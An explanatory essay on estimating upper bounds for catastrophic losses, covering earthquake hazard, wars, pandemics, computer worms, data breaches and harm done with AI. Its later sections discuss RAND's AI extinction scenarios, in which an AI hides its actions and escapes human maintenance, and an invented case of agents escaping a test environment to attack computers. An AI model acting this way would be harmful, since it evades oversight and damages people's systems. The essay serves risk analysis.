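The nuclear tests shattered cliffs and covered slopes with huge boulders. One explosion made a ridge retreat by 2 to 4 metres, as much as Yucca Mountain's cliffs erode in 200,000 to 400,000 years. The slopes below Yucca Mountain have fewer boulders than ordinary erosion should have supplied, and some of those boulders have lain there for hundreds of thousands of years. Hanks and colleagues conclude that shaking as strong as that from the tests has not occurred there for at least 250,000 years.

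The rock inside the mountain provides a much longer record. It formed from volcanic ash 12.8 million years ago, and gas bubbles left cavities that weaken it. Researchers crushed large samples in a laboratory to find out how much strain would visibly damage the rock, then calculated the shaking needed to produce that strain. The ground would have to move at 1.0 to 2.3 m/s if the rock is relatively weak, or 1.7 to 4.8 m/s if it is stronger. The researchers found no such damage in the tunnels.

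The undamaged cavities can also test the 1998 hazard curve. For the weaker rock, the curve implies an annual chance of damage of about 4.5 in a million. Over 12 million years, the expected number of damaging earthquakes is

12,000,000 × 0.0000045 = 54

so the chance of there having been none is effectively zero. To give the cavities even a 5 percent chance of surviving, the hazard would have to be 18 times lower. For the stronger rock it would have to be only 2.7 times lower, so the strength of this evidence depends on the laboratory measurements.

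Boulders balanced on the mountain's west face offer a similar test for less extreme shaking. Some would topple at about 0.5 g. Researchers dated the exposed surfaces by measuring chlorine-36, which cosmic rays produce in rock, and estimated that one stack, Nichole, has been unstable for about 180,000 years or more. The hazard would have to be 35 to 39 times lower than in the 1998 study for Nichole to have a 5 percent chance of still standing. This evidence is less secure than that from the cavities, because erosion makes a boulder more precarious over time and it is hard to establish when it became unstable. If the boulders became unstable only 15,000 years ago, the minimum suggested by coatings on their surfaces, their survival barely conflicts with the 1998 curve.

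### Where a bound gets its authority

The cavities and boulders provide the same kind of evidence that misled the mappers in Japan, a record in which nothing larger has happened. One difference is the length of the record. If magnitude 9 earthquakes strike off Tohoku every 350 years on average and at random, a 110-year record has a 73 percent chance of containing none. The cavities cover 12.8 million years, and researchers know roughly how much shaking would have damaged them. Hanks and colleagues also use the cavities only to show that strong shaking is rare, since shaking that has not yet occurred could still occur.

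A physical explanation isn't enough to establish a maximum either. The theory about plate age and speed had one, but seismologists found it only after taking the maxima from the earthquake record, to explain the pattern they saw there, so it could not be used to correct that record. Plate motion and rock strength, by contrast, can be measured without waiting for a giant earthquake.

An arbitrary cut-off is no better. Analysts at Yucca Mountain could have avoided the implausible numbers by cutting off the distribution of shaking at two or three standard deviations, but Hanks and colleagues know of no analysis that justifies doing so. Recorded ground velocities follow the usual distribution at least that far out, so the cut-off would exclude shaking that does occur.

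One test of a proposed maximum is whether it would have been lower if the largest event on record had never happened. The limit that Andrews and colleagues calculated would be the same, because it comes from friction, stress and the strength of rock. The maxima in the 1980 theory would have changed, and so would many estimates of probable maximum precipitation in the eastern United States if nobody had measured the storm at Smethport.

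## Ceilings that are certain but far away: wars, pandemics and computer worms

No war or pandemic can kill more people than are alive. Unlike many estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP), this ceiling doesn't depend on the largest event on record. But it is too far above the record to help planners much, since no recorded war has killed more than about 19 percent of the world's population. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can't infect more machines than are vulnerable to it. A fast worm can come close to that ceiling within minutes.

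### Fitting a bounded loss as if it had no bound

The rain gauge surveys found an average shape parameter ξ of about 0.1, but estimates for deaths in wars and pandemics are above 1. With ξ above 1 and no ceiling, a distribution has an infinite mean. The average of the recorded events never converges, because occasionally a new event is about as large as all the earlier ones combined. A finite population can't suffer an infinite average death toll, so an analyst has to put the ceiling back into the model in some way.

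Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, do this in three steps. They first replace each death toll Y with a number Z that has no upper limit:

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

H is the ceiling and L is the smallest toll included. With H at 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015, the formula turns a toll of 10 million into 10.007 million, 1 billion into 1.08 billion, and 7.1 billion into about 31 billion. It barely changes tolls of the size seen in history, but its output grows without limit as the toll approaches the ceiling.

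They then fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the transformed values, which gives ξ and a scale σ. Finally, they convert the fitted distribution back into deaths and calculate its mean:

mean = L + (H − L) × e^a × a^(1/ξ) × Γ(1 − 1/ξ, a), where a = σ/(ξH)

Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which any statistics program can evaluate. Cirillo and Taleb call the result the "shadow mean" because it isn't directly visible in the data.

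Their data cover 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They scaled every toll to the population of 2015, so a war that killed 1 percent of humanity counts as 72 million deaths. For wars above 145,000 deaths on this scale, ξ was 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13. The shadow mean was 36.9 million deaths, about twice the sample mean of 17.7 million. Putting the published values of ξ and σ into the formula gives about 31 million, which is still 1.7 times the sample mean. With other thresholds, the ratio of the shadow mean to the sample mean ranged from 1.85 to 2.88.

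Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020. For those that killed more than 200,000 people, they estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and the shadow mean at 20.1 million deaths, against a sample mean of 13.9 million. Using this shadow mean for the larger epidemics raised the overall mean, which includes the smaller ones, from 4.9 million to 7 million.

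These figures probably understate the gap. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a scale of 1.17 million to epidemics above 200,000 deaths, and with that value the formula gives a mean of about 57 million. It gives 20.1 million only with a smaller scale that describes all 72 epidemics together. So 20.1 million appears to be close to the shadow mean for all 72, which would make it about four times their sample mean of 4.9 million.

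### How much the ceiling matters

Suppose the death tolls of events that kill at least 100,000 people follow a power law, so that the chance of a toll above x is (100,000/x)^(1/ξ). If a toll drawn from this distribution is above the ceiling, the event kills everyone.

| ξ | Chance of more than 10 million deaths | Mean with a ceiling of 8 billion | Mean with a ceiling of 16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
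| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.2 million | 0.2 million |
| 1.2 | 2.2% | 3.4 million | 3.9 million |
| 1.6 | 5.6% | 18.2 million | 23.7 million |
| 2.0 | 10% | 56.5 million | 79.9 million |

Without a ceiling, the last three means would be infinite. With one, the mean depends much less on the ceiling's exact height than on the tail below it. Doubling the ceiling raises the mean by 30 percent when ξ is 1.6, whereas moving ξ from 1.2 to 2.0 multiplies the mean by 16. That range of ξ is well inside the 95 percent interval for pandemics, which runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. Cirillo and Taleb found a similarly small effect for wars, where raising the ceiling from 7.2 to 9 billion increased their shadow mean only from 36.9 to 40.4 million.

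With ξ at 1.6, nearly nine tenths of the mean death toll comes from events that kill more than 100 million people, although only 1.3 percent of events are that large. The table of epidemics contains only one event of that size, the Black Death. Any estimate of a pandemic's expected toll therefore relies on a part of the curve with almost no data. The chance of more than 10 million deaths is easier to estimate and doesn't depend on the ceiling.

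### Objections to the data and the fit

Historical death tolls are unreliable, as Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge. Estimates of deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million, and Cirillo and Taleb think the usual figure of 13 million could be ten times too high. Historians also group many campaigns under one name, such as the Mongol invasions, which turns smaller wars into a few enormous ones. The epidemic tolls come largely from lists on websites, including Wikipedia. COVID-19 is listed with 133,500 deaths, the count in April 2020, which put it below the threshold for the fit.

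To test whether such errors matter, Cirillo and Taleb randomly varied every epidemic's death toll by up to 20 percent, and ξ stayed above 1 in all 10,000 runs. This test seems too gentle, because their own table gives a range of 17 to 100 million deaths for the 1918 influenza, or about 70 percent either side of the middle. They also removed up to seven epidemics at random and still found a very heavy tail. For wars, they drew 100,000 new samples from the data, and ξ fell to 1 or below in less than 0.5 percent of them. The heavy tail therefore looks fairly secure, but the exact value of ξ is much less so.

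Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, objects to Cirillo and Taleb's choice of curve. He found that the same 72 epidemics were described well by a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. A log-normal's tail eventually falls faster than any power law, and its mean is finite even without a ceiling. Artificial data drawn from the fitted log-normal reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. The estimated tail also became lighter as Corral raised the cut-off, as expected for a log-normal. A power law described the data as well as a log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, which each caused more than about 350,000 deaths.

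Corral is right that 72 epidemics can't establish a power law, but the log-normal he fitted instead isn't much more reassuring. Its mean is about 25 million deaths, and more than half of that comes from epidemics with death tolls larger than the world's population. Excluding those impossible cases lowers the mean to about 11 million, still more than twice the sample mean of 4.9 million. Under either distribution, the average of past epidemics underestimates the expected toll, and the calculation gives a sensible figure only if deaths are capped at the world's population.

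The long gaps between great wars also make it hard to show that war is in decline. In Cirillo and Taleb's unscaled data, wars with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average. If such wars begin at random at that rate, the chance of none in 60 years is about 50 percent, so going that long without one is weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

### A worm that reached its ceiling

The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 among computers running certain Microsoft database software. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many owners hadn't installed it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Slammer Worm Dissection*, found that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher.

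A worm of this kind follows the logistic curve, which also describes simple epidemics:

new infections per second = r × I × (1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N the number of vulnerable machines, and r the initial growth rate. While I is small, the infection grows exponentially. As I approaches N, the worm mostly finds machines that are immune or already infected, and growth stops. An earlier report by the same researchers, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), put the initial doubling time at 8.5 seconds. At that pace, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. The real spread took longer because the worm clogged the networks.

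Speed didn't determine how many machines a worm infected. The Code Red worm of 2001 doubled only every 37 minutes, but it infected 359,000 machines, nearly five times as many as Slammer. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could, so the defence did little to reduce its total.

The ceiling is a realistic forecast for a worm like this, but a remote limit for a war. Computer owners can also lower the worm's ceiling in advance by installing the patch. If half of them had done so, N would have been half as large.

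The ceiling limits only the number of infected machines, but much of the harm happened elsewhere. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing problems such as cancelled flights and cash machine outages. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would have been far more severe if the worm had carried such instructions or attacked more widely used software. To estimate the greatest possible damage, an analyst needs both N and the harm per infected machine, including harm to people whose own computers were never infected.

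### Putting a price on the worst case

In 2004, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, two of the researchers who had studied Slammer, imagined the worst plausible worm that could attack common Windows services in the United States and made a crude estimate of its cost (Bekker, 2004, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*). They wanted to know how seriously society should take the threat and how much it should spend on defence.

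Like experts estimating PMP, Weaver and Paxson combined severe but plausible conditions into one event and didn't give it a probability. But hydrometeorologists can scale up recorded storms, while Weaver and Paxson had no observed worm of comparable destructiveness to start from, so their figure depends more on judgement.

Real attacks give only a partial check on the $50 billion figure. NotPetya spread from Ukraine in 2017, and the food company Mondelez claimed $100 million from its insurer for the damage, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*. It would take 500 losses of that size to reach $50 billion. That total seems large but not absurd for an attack on software that most companies use.

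The London insurance market Lloyd's (2023) published a much larger estimate. In its scenario, attackers hide malicious code in routine updates to software that banks use to verify payments, and tens of thousands of networks receive it at once. Lloyd's put the loss to the world economy at $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion over five years, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed that one update can disable computers around the world even without an attacker.

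The average is 70 times Weaver and Paxson's figure, but the two measure different things. Lloyd's counts lost output worldwide over five years. The United States accounts for $1.1 trillion of that, which is still 22 times the 2004 estimate, without adjusting for inflation or the economy's greater dependence on computers. The scenario is also more severe than the British government's worst case for financial networks. The Record notes that the government modelled an attack on a single network, whereas Lloyd's assumed several unprecedented attacks at the same time.

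Unlike Weaver and Paxson, Lloyd's gives probabilities, but they are ambiguous. It puts the chance of the mildest version at 3.32 percent in the next five years but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event. A 1 in 30 chance each year would mean about a 16 percent chance over five years. The expected loss of $140 billion is based on the lower figure, so it could be nearly five times too small if the annual rates are correct.

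More than half of that expected loss comes from the mildest version, the opposite of the pattern in the pandemic example. One reason is that Lloyd's considers only three sizes of loss, none above $16 trillion. If cyber losses have a heavy tail, leaving out larger losses could miss much of the risk.

### A ceiling estimated from data breaches

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, tried to estimate a ceiling from data on past breaches. They collected 619 breaches of organizations between January 2007 and April 2015, each involving the loss of more than 50,000 personal records, such as names, passwords or card numbers. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the logarithms of the 50 largest. The shape parameter was −0.78, with a standard error of 0.15, which is strong statistical evidence of an upper limit.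 They estimated the maximum at about 200 million records in 2015 and expected it to grow by 50 percent in five years, to about 300 million.

Below this maximum, the distribution of breach sizes had an extremely heavy tail that was getting heavier. By 2015, a breach of more than 50,000 records had a 10 percent chance of exceeding 10 million records. Without a ceiling, the mean breach size would have been infinite, as with wars.

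The estimate was far too low. In 2017 Yahoo announced that a theft in 2013 had affected all 3 billion of its accounts, 15 times the estimated maximum for 2015. The theft took place during the period that Wheatley and colleagues studied, but it was missing from their catalogue because nobody had disclosed it, just as a storm over empty country can go unrecorded. They had also left out the nearly 40 percent of recorded breaches whose size was unknown.

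Wheatley and colleagues warned that the limit might not hold, because the data might not yet include a larger kind of breach. They pointed out that Facebook alone held information on 1.4 billion users. That number was seven times their statistical maximum, and anyone could have found it without breach data.

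## Physical and logistical limits on harm done with AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm when people misuse it or when an AI system causes damage by itself. The record of such harm is too short to show a maximum, so any upper bound has to be estimated from what the harm would require. AI systems can do a limited amount of work, a harmful project may need materials, labour and time, and a limited number of people and things are exposed to it.

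Some of these limits are physical, set by natural law or by how much is exposed to harm. Others are logistical, set by materials, transport, labour, time or opposition. The lowest limit sets the maximum harm, and which limit is lowest depends on the kind of harm. For a computer worm it is usually the number of vulnerable machines, but for a project that has to build something it may be the supply of a single part.

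### How much work AI can do

AI systems run on chips, and chips need electricity, so the power supply limits how many copies of a system can run at once:

number of copies = power available / power per copy

Suppose a data centre supplies its chips with 100 megawatts and each copy of an AI model needs 500 watts on average. The data centre can then run 200,000 copies. If programmers halve the power each copy needs, the same chips can run 400,000. A ceiling calculated from chips and power can therefore be out of date within months.

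Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimated where such improvements would have to end. They measured progress in effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for software efficiency. They ignored human obstacles such as regulation, and described the work as a rough note.

| Source of growth | Possible increase in effective compute |
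|---|---|
| Better software | about 10¹³ times |
| More efficient chips | about 10⁶ times |
| More chips, powered by energy captured on Earth | about 10⁵ times |
| More chips, powered by all the sun's output | a further 10⁹ times |

The first three rows multiply to 10²⁴, and the last raises the total to 10³³.

The estimate for chips has the firmest basis because it rests on Landauer's limit, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a chip can perform at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips performed about 10¹³ per joule when Davidson and colleagues wrote, so their efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million before reaching the limit. The limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information.

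The software estimate is much less certain. Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations and guessed that OpenAI would need 10²⁹ to train GPT-6, so matching the brain's efficiency would bring a gain of 10⁵. They multiplied this by another 10⁴ to 10¹², partly because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible design. This gives a range of 10⁹ to 10¹⁷ for software, with a midpoint of 10¹³. Like the largest storm on record, the brain's efficiency shows what is possible but not how much higher the limit is.

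A possible increase of 10²⁴ is also far too large to help anyone plan. Shortages of power or chips could stop growth much sooner. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic, which develops Claude, considers this unlikely because the trend has not flattened so far.

The absence of a visible slowdown in a trend is weak evidence that its limit is far away. Logistic growth, such as the spread of a computer worm, barely slows at first. The growth rate is still 99 percent of its original value at 1 percent of the ceiling, and 90 percent at 10 percent of the ceiling. A trend could therefore look almost exponential when it is only about three doublings below its limit.

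There may also be a limit on the speed of growth. If AI systems develop their own successors, each generation might finish the next one sooner. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time for endless doublings is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

so capability becomes infinite after two years, which is impossible. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth of this kind would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the time between generations. If no doubling in the example can take less than a month, capability grows about 45-fold in 24 months. It then keeps doubling every month, so a minimum generation time limits how fast capability grows but not how far.

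### Work that computers can't speed up

More computing doesn't speed up every part of a project. By Amdahl's law, the part of a job that gets no faster limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose a project needs 100 days of planning and 300 days of construction, deliveries and testing. If AI made the planning instantaneous, the project would still take 300 days, only a quarter less than before. The Decoder reports a similar effect at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the bottleneck.

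In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much this matters in a biology laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly chose 77 participants to use the leading language models, while the other 76 had only ordinary internet sources.

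Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 percent and 12 percent. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of people with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

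A modest gain at each step can matter over a long project. If a project has five independent steps, each with a 30 percent chance of success, it succeeds about once in 410 attempts. Multiplying each chance by 1.4 raises the overall rate to about once in 77. But if one step is impossible, help with the other four leaves the project's chance of success at zero.

The benefit was much larger in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices did biology tasks on a computer rather than in a laboratory. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that hands-on work was an obstacle for novices in 2025.

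The general size of that obstacle is harder to estimate. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and its materials, which a real project would have to obtain. But trained people would need less help than novices, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### RAND's study of human extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report from the American research institute RAND, examines the physical obstacles to AI causing human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether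 AI could kill every human being, not whether it would try.

The team studied nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.

The team could not rule out extinction through disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Communities would also isolate themselves, so an AI would need some way to reach them after the rest of society had collapsed.

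The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens*, the report calls it "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear how AI would help cause it. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer writes that the quantity needed is smaller than the mass of plastic people produce each year. Industrial capacity therefore does not rule out this scenario, and the main obstacle is that other people would notice.

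Vermeer judged that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control key physical systems, be able to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to keep running without human maintenance. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing.

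How reassuring the four requirements are depends on whether they are independent. If each has a 10 percent chance of being met and they are independent, the chance that all four are met is 1 in 10,000. If a single advance in AI would meet all of them at once, the chance is 1 in 10, a thousand times higher. These figures are illustrative and are not RAND's.

The team also set an extreme threshold, human extinction. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would leave four billion people alive, so a finding that AI probably can't cause extinction puts almost no limit on smaller disasters. The team acknowledges that an attacker could combine several methods, and ruling out each one separately doesn't rule out the combination.

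*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that advanced AI would have no reason to keep to three methods. It also argues that taking control of a society requires far fewer deaths than destroying it. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, or one in every 7,800 inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

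The Dutch example is a poor measure of how little force is enough, because a foreign army had already invaded. A reader also complained that the reply lacked a concrete example. But the objection identifies a gap in RAND's approach, since a limit on how many people an attack can kill doesn't limit what the attacker can do after winning.

### A speed limit from waste heat

Physics can at least limit how fast some disasters unfold. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) contains an early calculation of such a limit for microscopic robots that copy themselves using living matter. Nobody has built such robots, but the fear that they might consume the whole biosphere was already well known as the "gray goo" problem.

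With nothing to slow them down, the robots would multiply exponentially. If their number grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 100 seconds, the time for one robot to turn the world's living matter into robots is

100 × ln(final mass / starting mass) = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or about two hours.

Freitas then looked for limits that would lengthen this time. Robots drifting on the wind from one starting point would need at least three weeks to cover the Earth, though they could avoid this delay by starting from many places. A shortage of sulphur could slow their copying by up to 41 times. Waste heat turned out to be the strictest limit. He assumed that building a kilogram of robots would release about 100 megajoules, so the last doubling would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. An Earth that was 4 °C warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it received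 from the sun. Getting rid of the heat would therefore take

5 × 10²³ / 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20. Faster robots would heat the planet more. Finishing the last doubling in about four months would warm it by nearly 20 °C, so somebody would notice.

The law relating temperature to radiation is well established, but the 100-megajoule figure is a guess about engineering. Freitas cites a theoretical argument that it could be as low as 0.1 megajoules, in which case the last doubling would take 14 hours instead of 19 months. He knew of no design that could achieve this, but the range shows that a ceiling derived from an exact physical law can still be uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

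The calculation also doesn't estimate how much damage the robots would eventually do. It is useful for showing how much time people might have to respond, but that time helps only if they have a defence ready. In their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Ralph Merkle judge that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop.

### Robots and the supply of parts

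Ordinary robots could remove some of the physical obstacles much sooner. RAND's pathogen scenario requires an AI to have either human helpers or generally capable robots, and factories can make only a limited number of robots a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly output could grow if demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots had become able to do most manual work. The last two columns give yearly production by the end of 2030.

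| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Achievable by 2030 | More ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The tightest limit on humanoids is the supply of precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs about six, so present supply would support

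3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

if nobody used these parts for anything else. That is about 30 times the number made in 2025. If output went on doubling every six months, it would reach this limit in about two and a half years.

Reducer production is a logistical limit that analysts can measure, but it can rise. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase production 10 to 30 times by 2030. The fastest new factories in China take six to nine months to build, while those in the West usually take more than two years. During the Second World War, American output of synthetic rubber grew more than fourfold a year, but creating the industry still took four years.

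These estimates assume that people run the factories. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what could happen if AI and robots did the work, including making more robots. Labour would then no longer limit production. An AI that could run its own industry would also meet RAND's requirement of surviving without human maintenance.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a simple argument that this growth could be fast. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If its owner spent all the savings on more robots, the number could double every six weeks. This estimate ignores electricity and repairs. Even the fastest new factory takes six months to build, so construction time, rather than money, would limit growth at first.

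The fastest-breeding organisms don't set an upper bound on how quickly robots could double, because evolution hasn't necessarily produced the fastest growth possible. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected to using them as a bound, comparing it to using a cheetah's speed as the limit for a machine. Engineers have already built machines that outrun every animal.

### What is exposed, and who pays

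Like a war or a computer worm, AI can't harm more people or machines than exist. As people adopt AI, they put the same software into more machines, which raises the upper limit on how many machines it can harm.

If a manufacturer used the same software in all its robots, one fault could affect every one of them, so the number at risk would grow with production. Denain and Rivière report that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, has about 40 percent of the world market for four-legged robots, which would be roughly 32,000 of those made in 2025. If the world made 8 million robots a year, a manufacturer with the same share would make 3.2 million of them.

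As with worms, the maximum harm depends on more than the number of machines. A faulty robot that stops moving does little harm in a warehouse but might do a great deal in a hospital.

Contracts and laws provide much more exact ceilings, but they limit what one party must pay rather than the total damage. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay at most $10 million, it can't lose more than $10 billion on them. Its customers could lose $100 billion in the same event and would have to bear the other $90 billion themselves. Many countries similarly cap what the operator of a nuclear power plant must pay after an accident. Radiation can do more damage than the cap covers, and the rest of the cost falls on victims or the government.

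A low cap on liability can make harm more likely. Suppose an AI company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and could prevent it by spending $5 million a year. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so prevention is worth the money. But if the law caps the company's liability at $200 million, the company's expected loss is $2 million a year, and it saves an average of $3 million a year by doing nothing.

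### Trying the PMP procedure on AI

An analyst could try the steps for estimating probable maximum precipitation (PMP) on an AI incident instead of a storm.

Consider an invented case. During a test, 100 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, get out of their test environment. For 10 hours they run unwanted code on other people's computers, and they reach 20 of them. Each costs $5,000 to repair. The equivalent of the rainfall equation is

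damage = agents × hours × computers reached per agent per hour × cost per computer

which gives 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $100,000. The analyst now moves the incident to a group of hospitals, where each affected computer costs $20,000, and raises the other quantities to the highest values that seem possible.

| Step | Change | Computers reached | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed incident | | 20 | $0.1 million |
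| Move to hospitals | $5,000 to $20,000 per computer | 20 | $0.4 million |
| Maximize agents | 100 to 10,000 | 2,000 | $40 million |
| Maximize time | 10 to 50 hours | 10,000 | $200 million |
| Maximize skill | 0.02 to 0.1 computers per agent per hour | 50,000 | $1,000 million |
| Apply the limit on exposure | only 30,000 vulnerable computers | 30,000 | $600 million |

The arithmetic works, but the result depends far more on the assumptions than on the incident. The three maximizations multiply the damage by 2,500, far beyond the usual limit of 1.5 for a storm. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the estimate before the last step could be anywhere from $125 million to $8 billion. The last step, counting the vulnerable computers, cuts the top of that range to $600 million and so limits the estimate more than anything in the observed incident does.

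The maximum values are also much harder to choose than a maximum dew point, for which there are decades of measurements. The analyst could limit the number of agents to what existing chips can run, but that limit rises with every new data centre and every improvement in software. A limit from physics would be permanent, but at 10²⁴ times present capacity it would be too high to be useful.

A longer catalogue of AI incidents would help less than a longer record of rainfall does. Incidents are recorded only when somebody notices and reports them, so the catalogue would probably miss many of the most successful attacks, just as the catalogue of data breaches missed the theft from Yahoo. The PMP method also requires that some recorded event came close to the worst possible, and there is no reason to think that any recorded AI incident did. An accident during a test gives little idea of what a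 determined attacker could do with the same agents.

Multiplying the factors as if they were independent would be unjustified even with good data on each, because one improvement in AI can change them all at once. If a new model is twice as skilled, needs half the power per copy and avoids detection for twice as long, the damage increases eightfold, but an analyst who studied only its skill would expect the damage to double.

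Such improvements can arrive before a study is finished. During Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, which participants then used. If agents' skill doubled every six months, an estimate that was correct today would be too low by a factor of 4 after one year and 64 after three. By contrast, the PMP estimates that Hurricane Harvey's rainfall narrowly exceeded were decades old.

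Attackers also differ from storms in that they respond to defences. Suppose ten similar companies each have a 1 percent annual chance of a serious attack, and five of them improve their security. If the attackers turn to the other five, each of those has a 2 percent chance, and the expected number of attacks stays the same. An analyst who estimated the risk from past attacks would wrongly expect the number to fall by half.

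Defenders can adapt too, and unlike dam engineers, they can lower the upper bound. If the hospitals in the example repaired 20,000 of their 30,000 vulnerable computers, the maximum damage would fall from $600 million to $200 million, however many agents took part. For larger threats, Vermeer similarly recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. Each measure would make extinction harder to cause, whether or not AI was involved.
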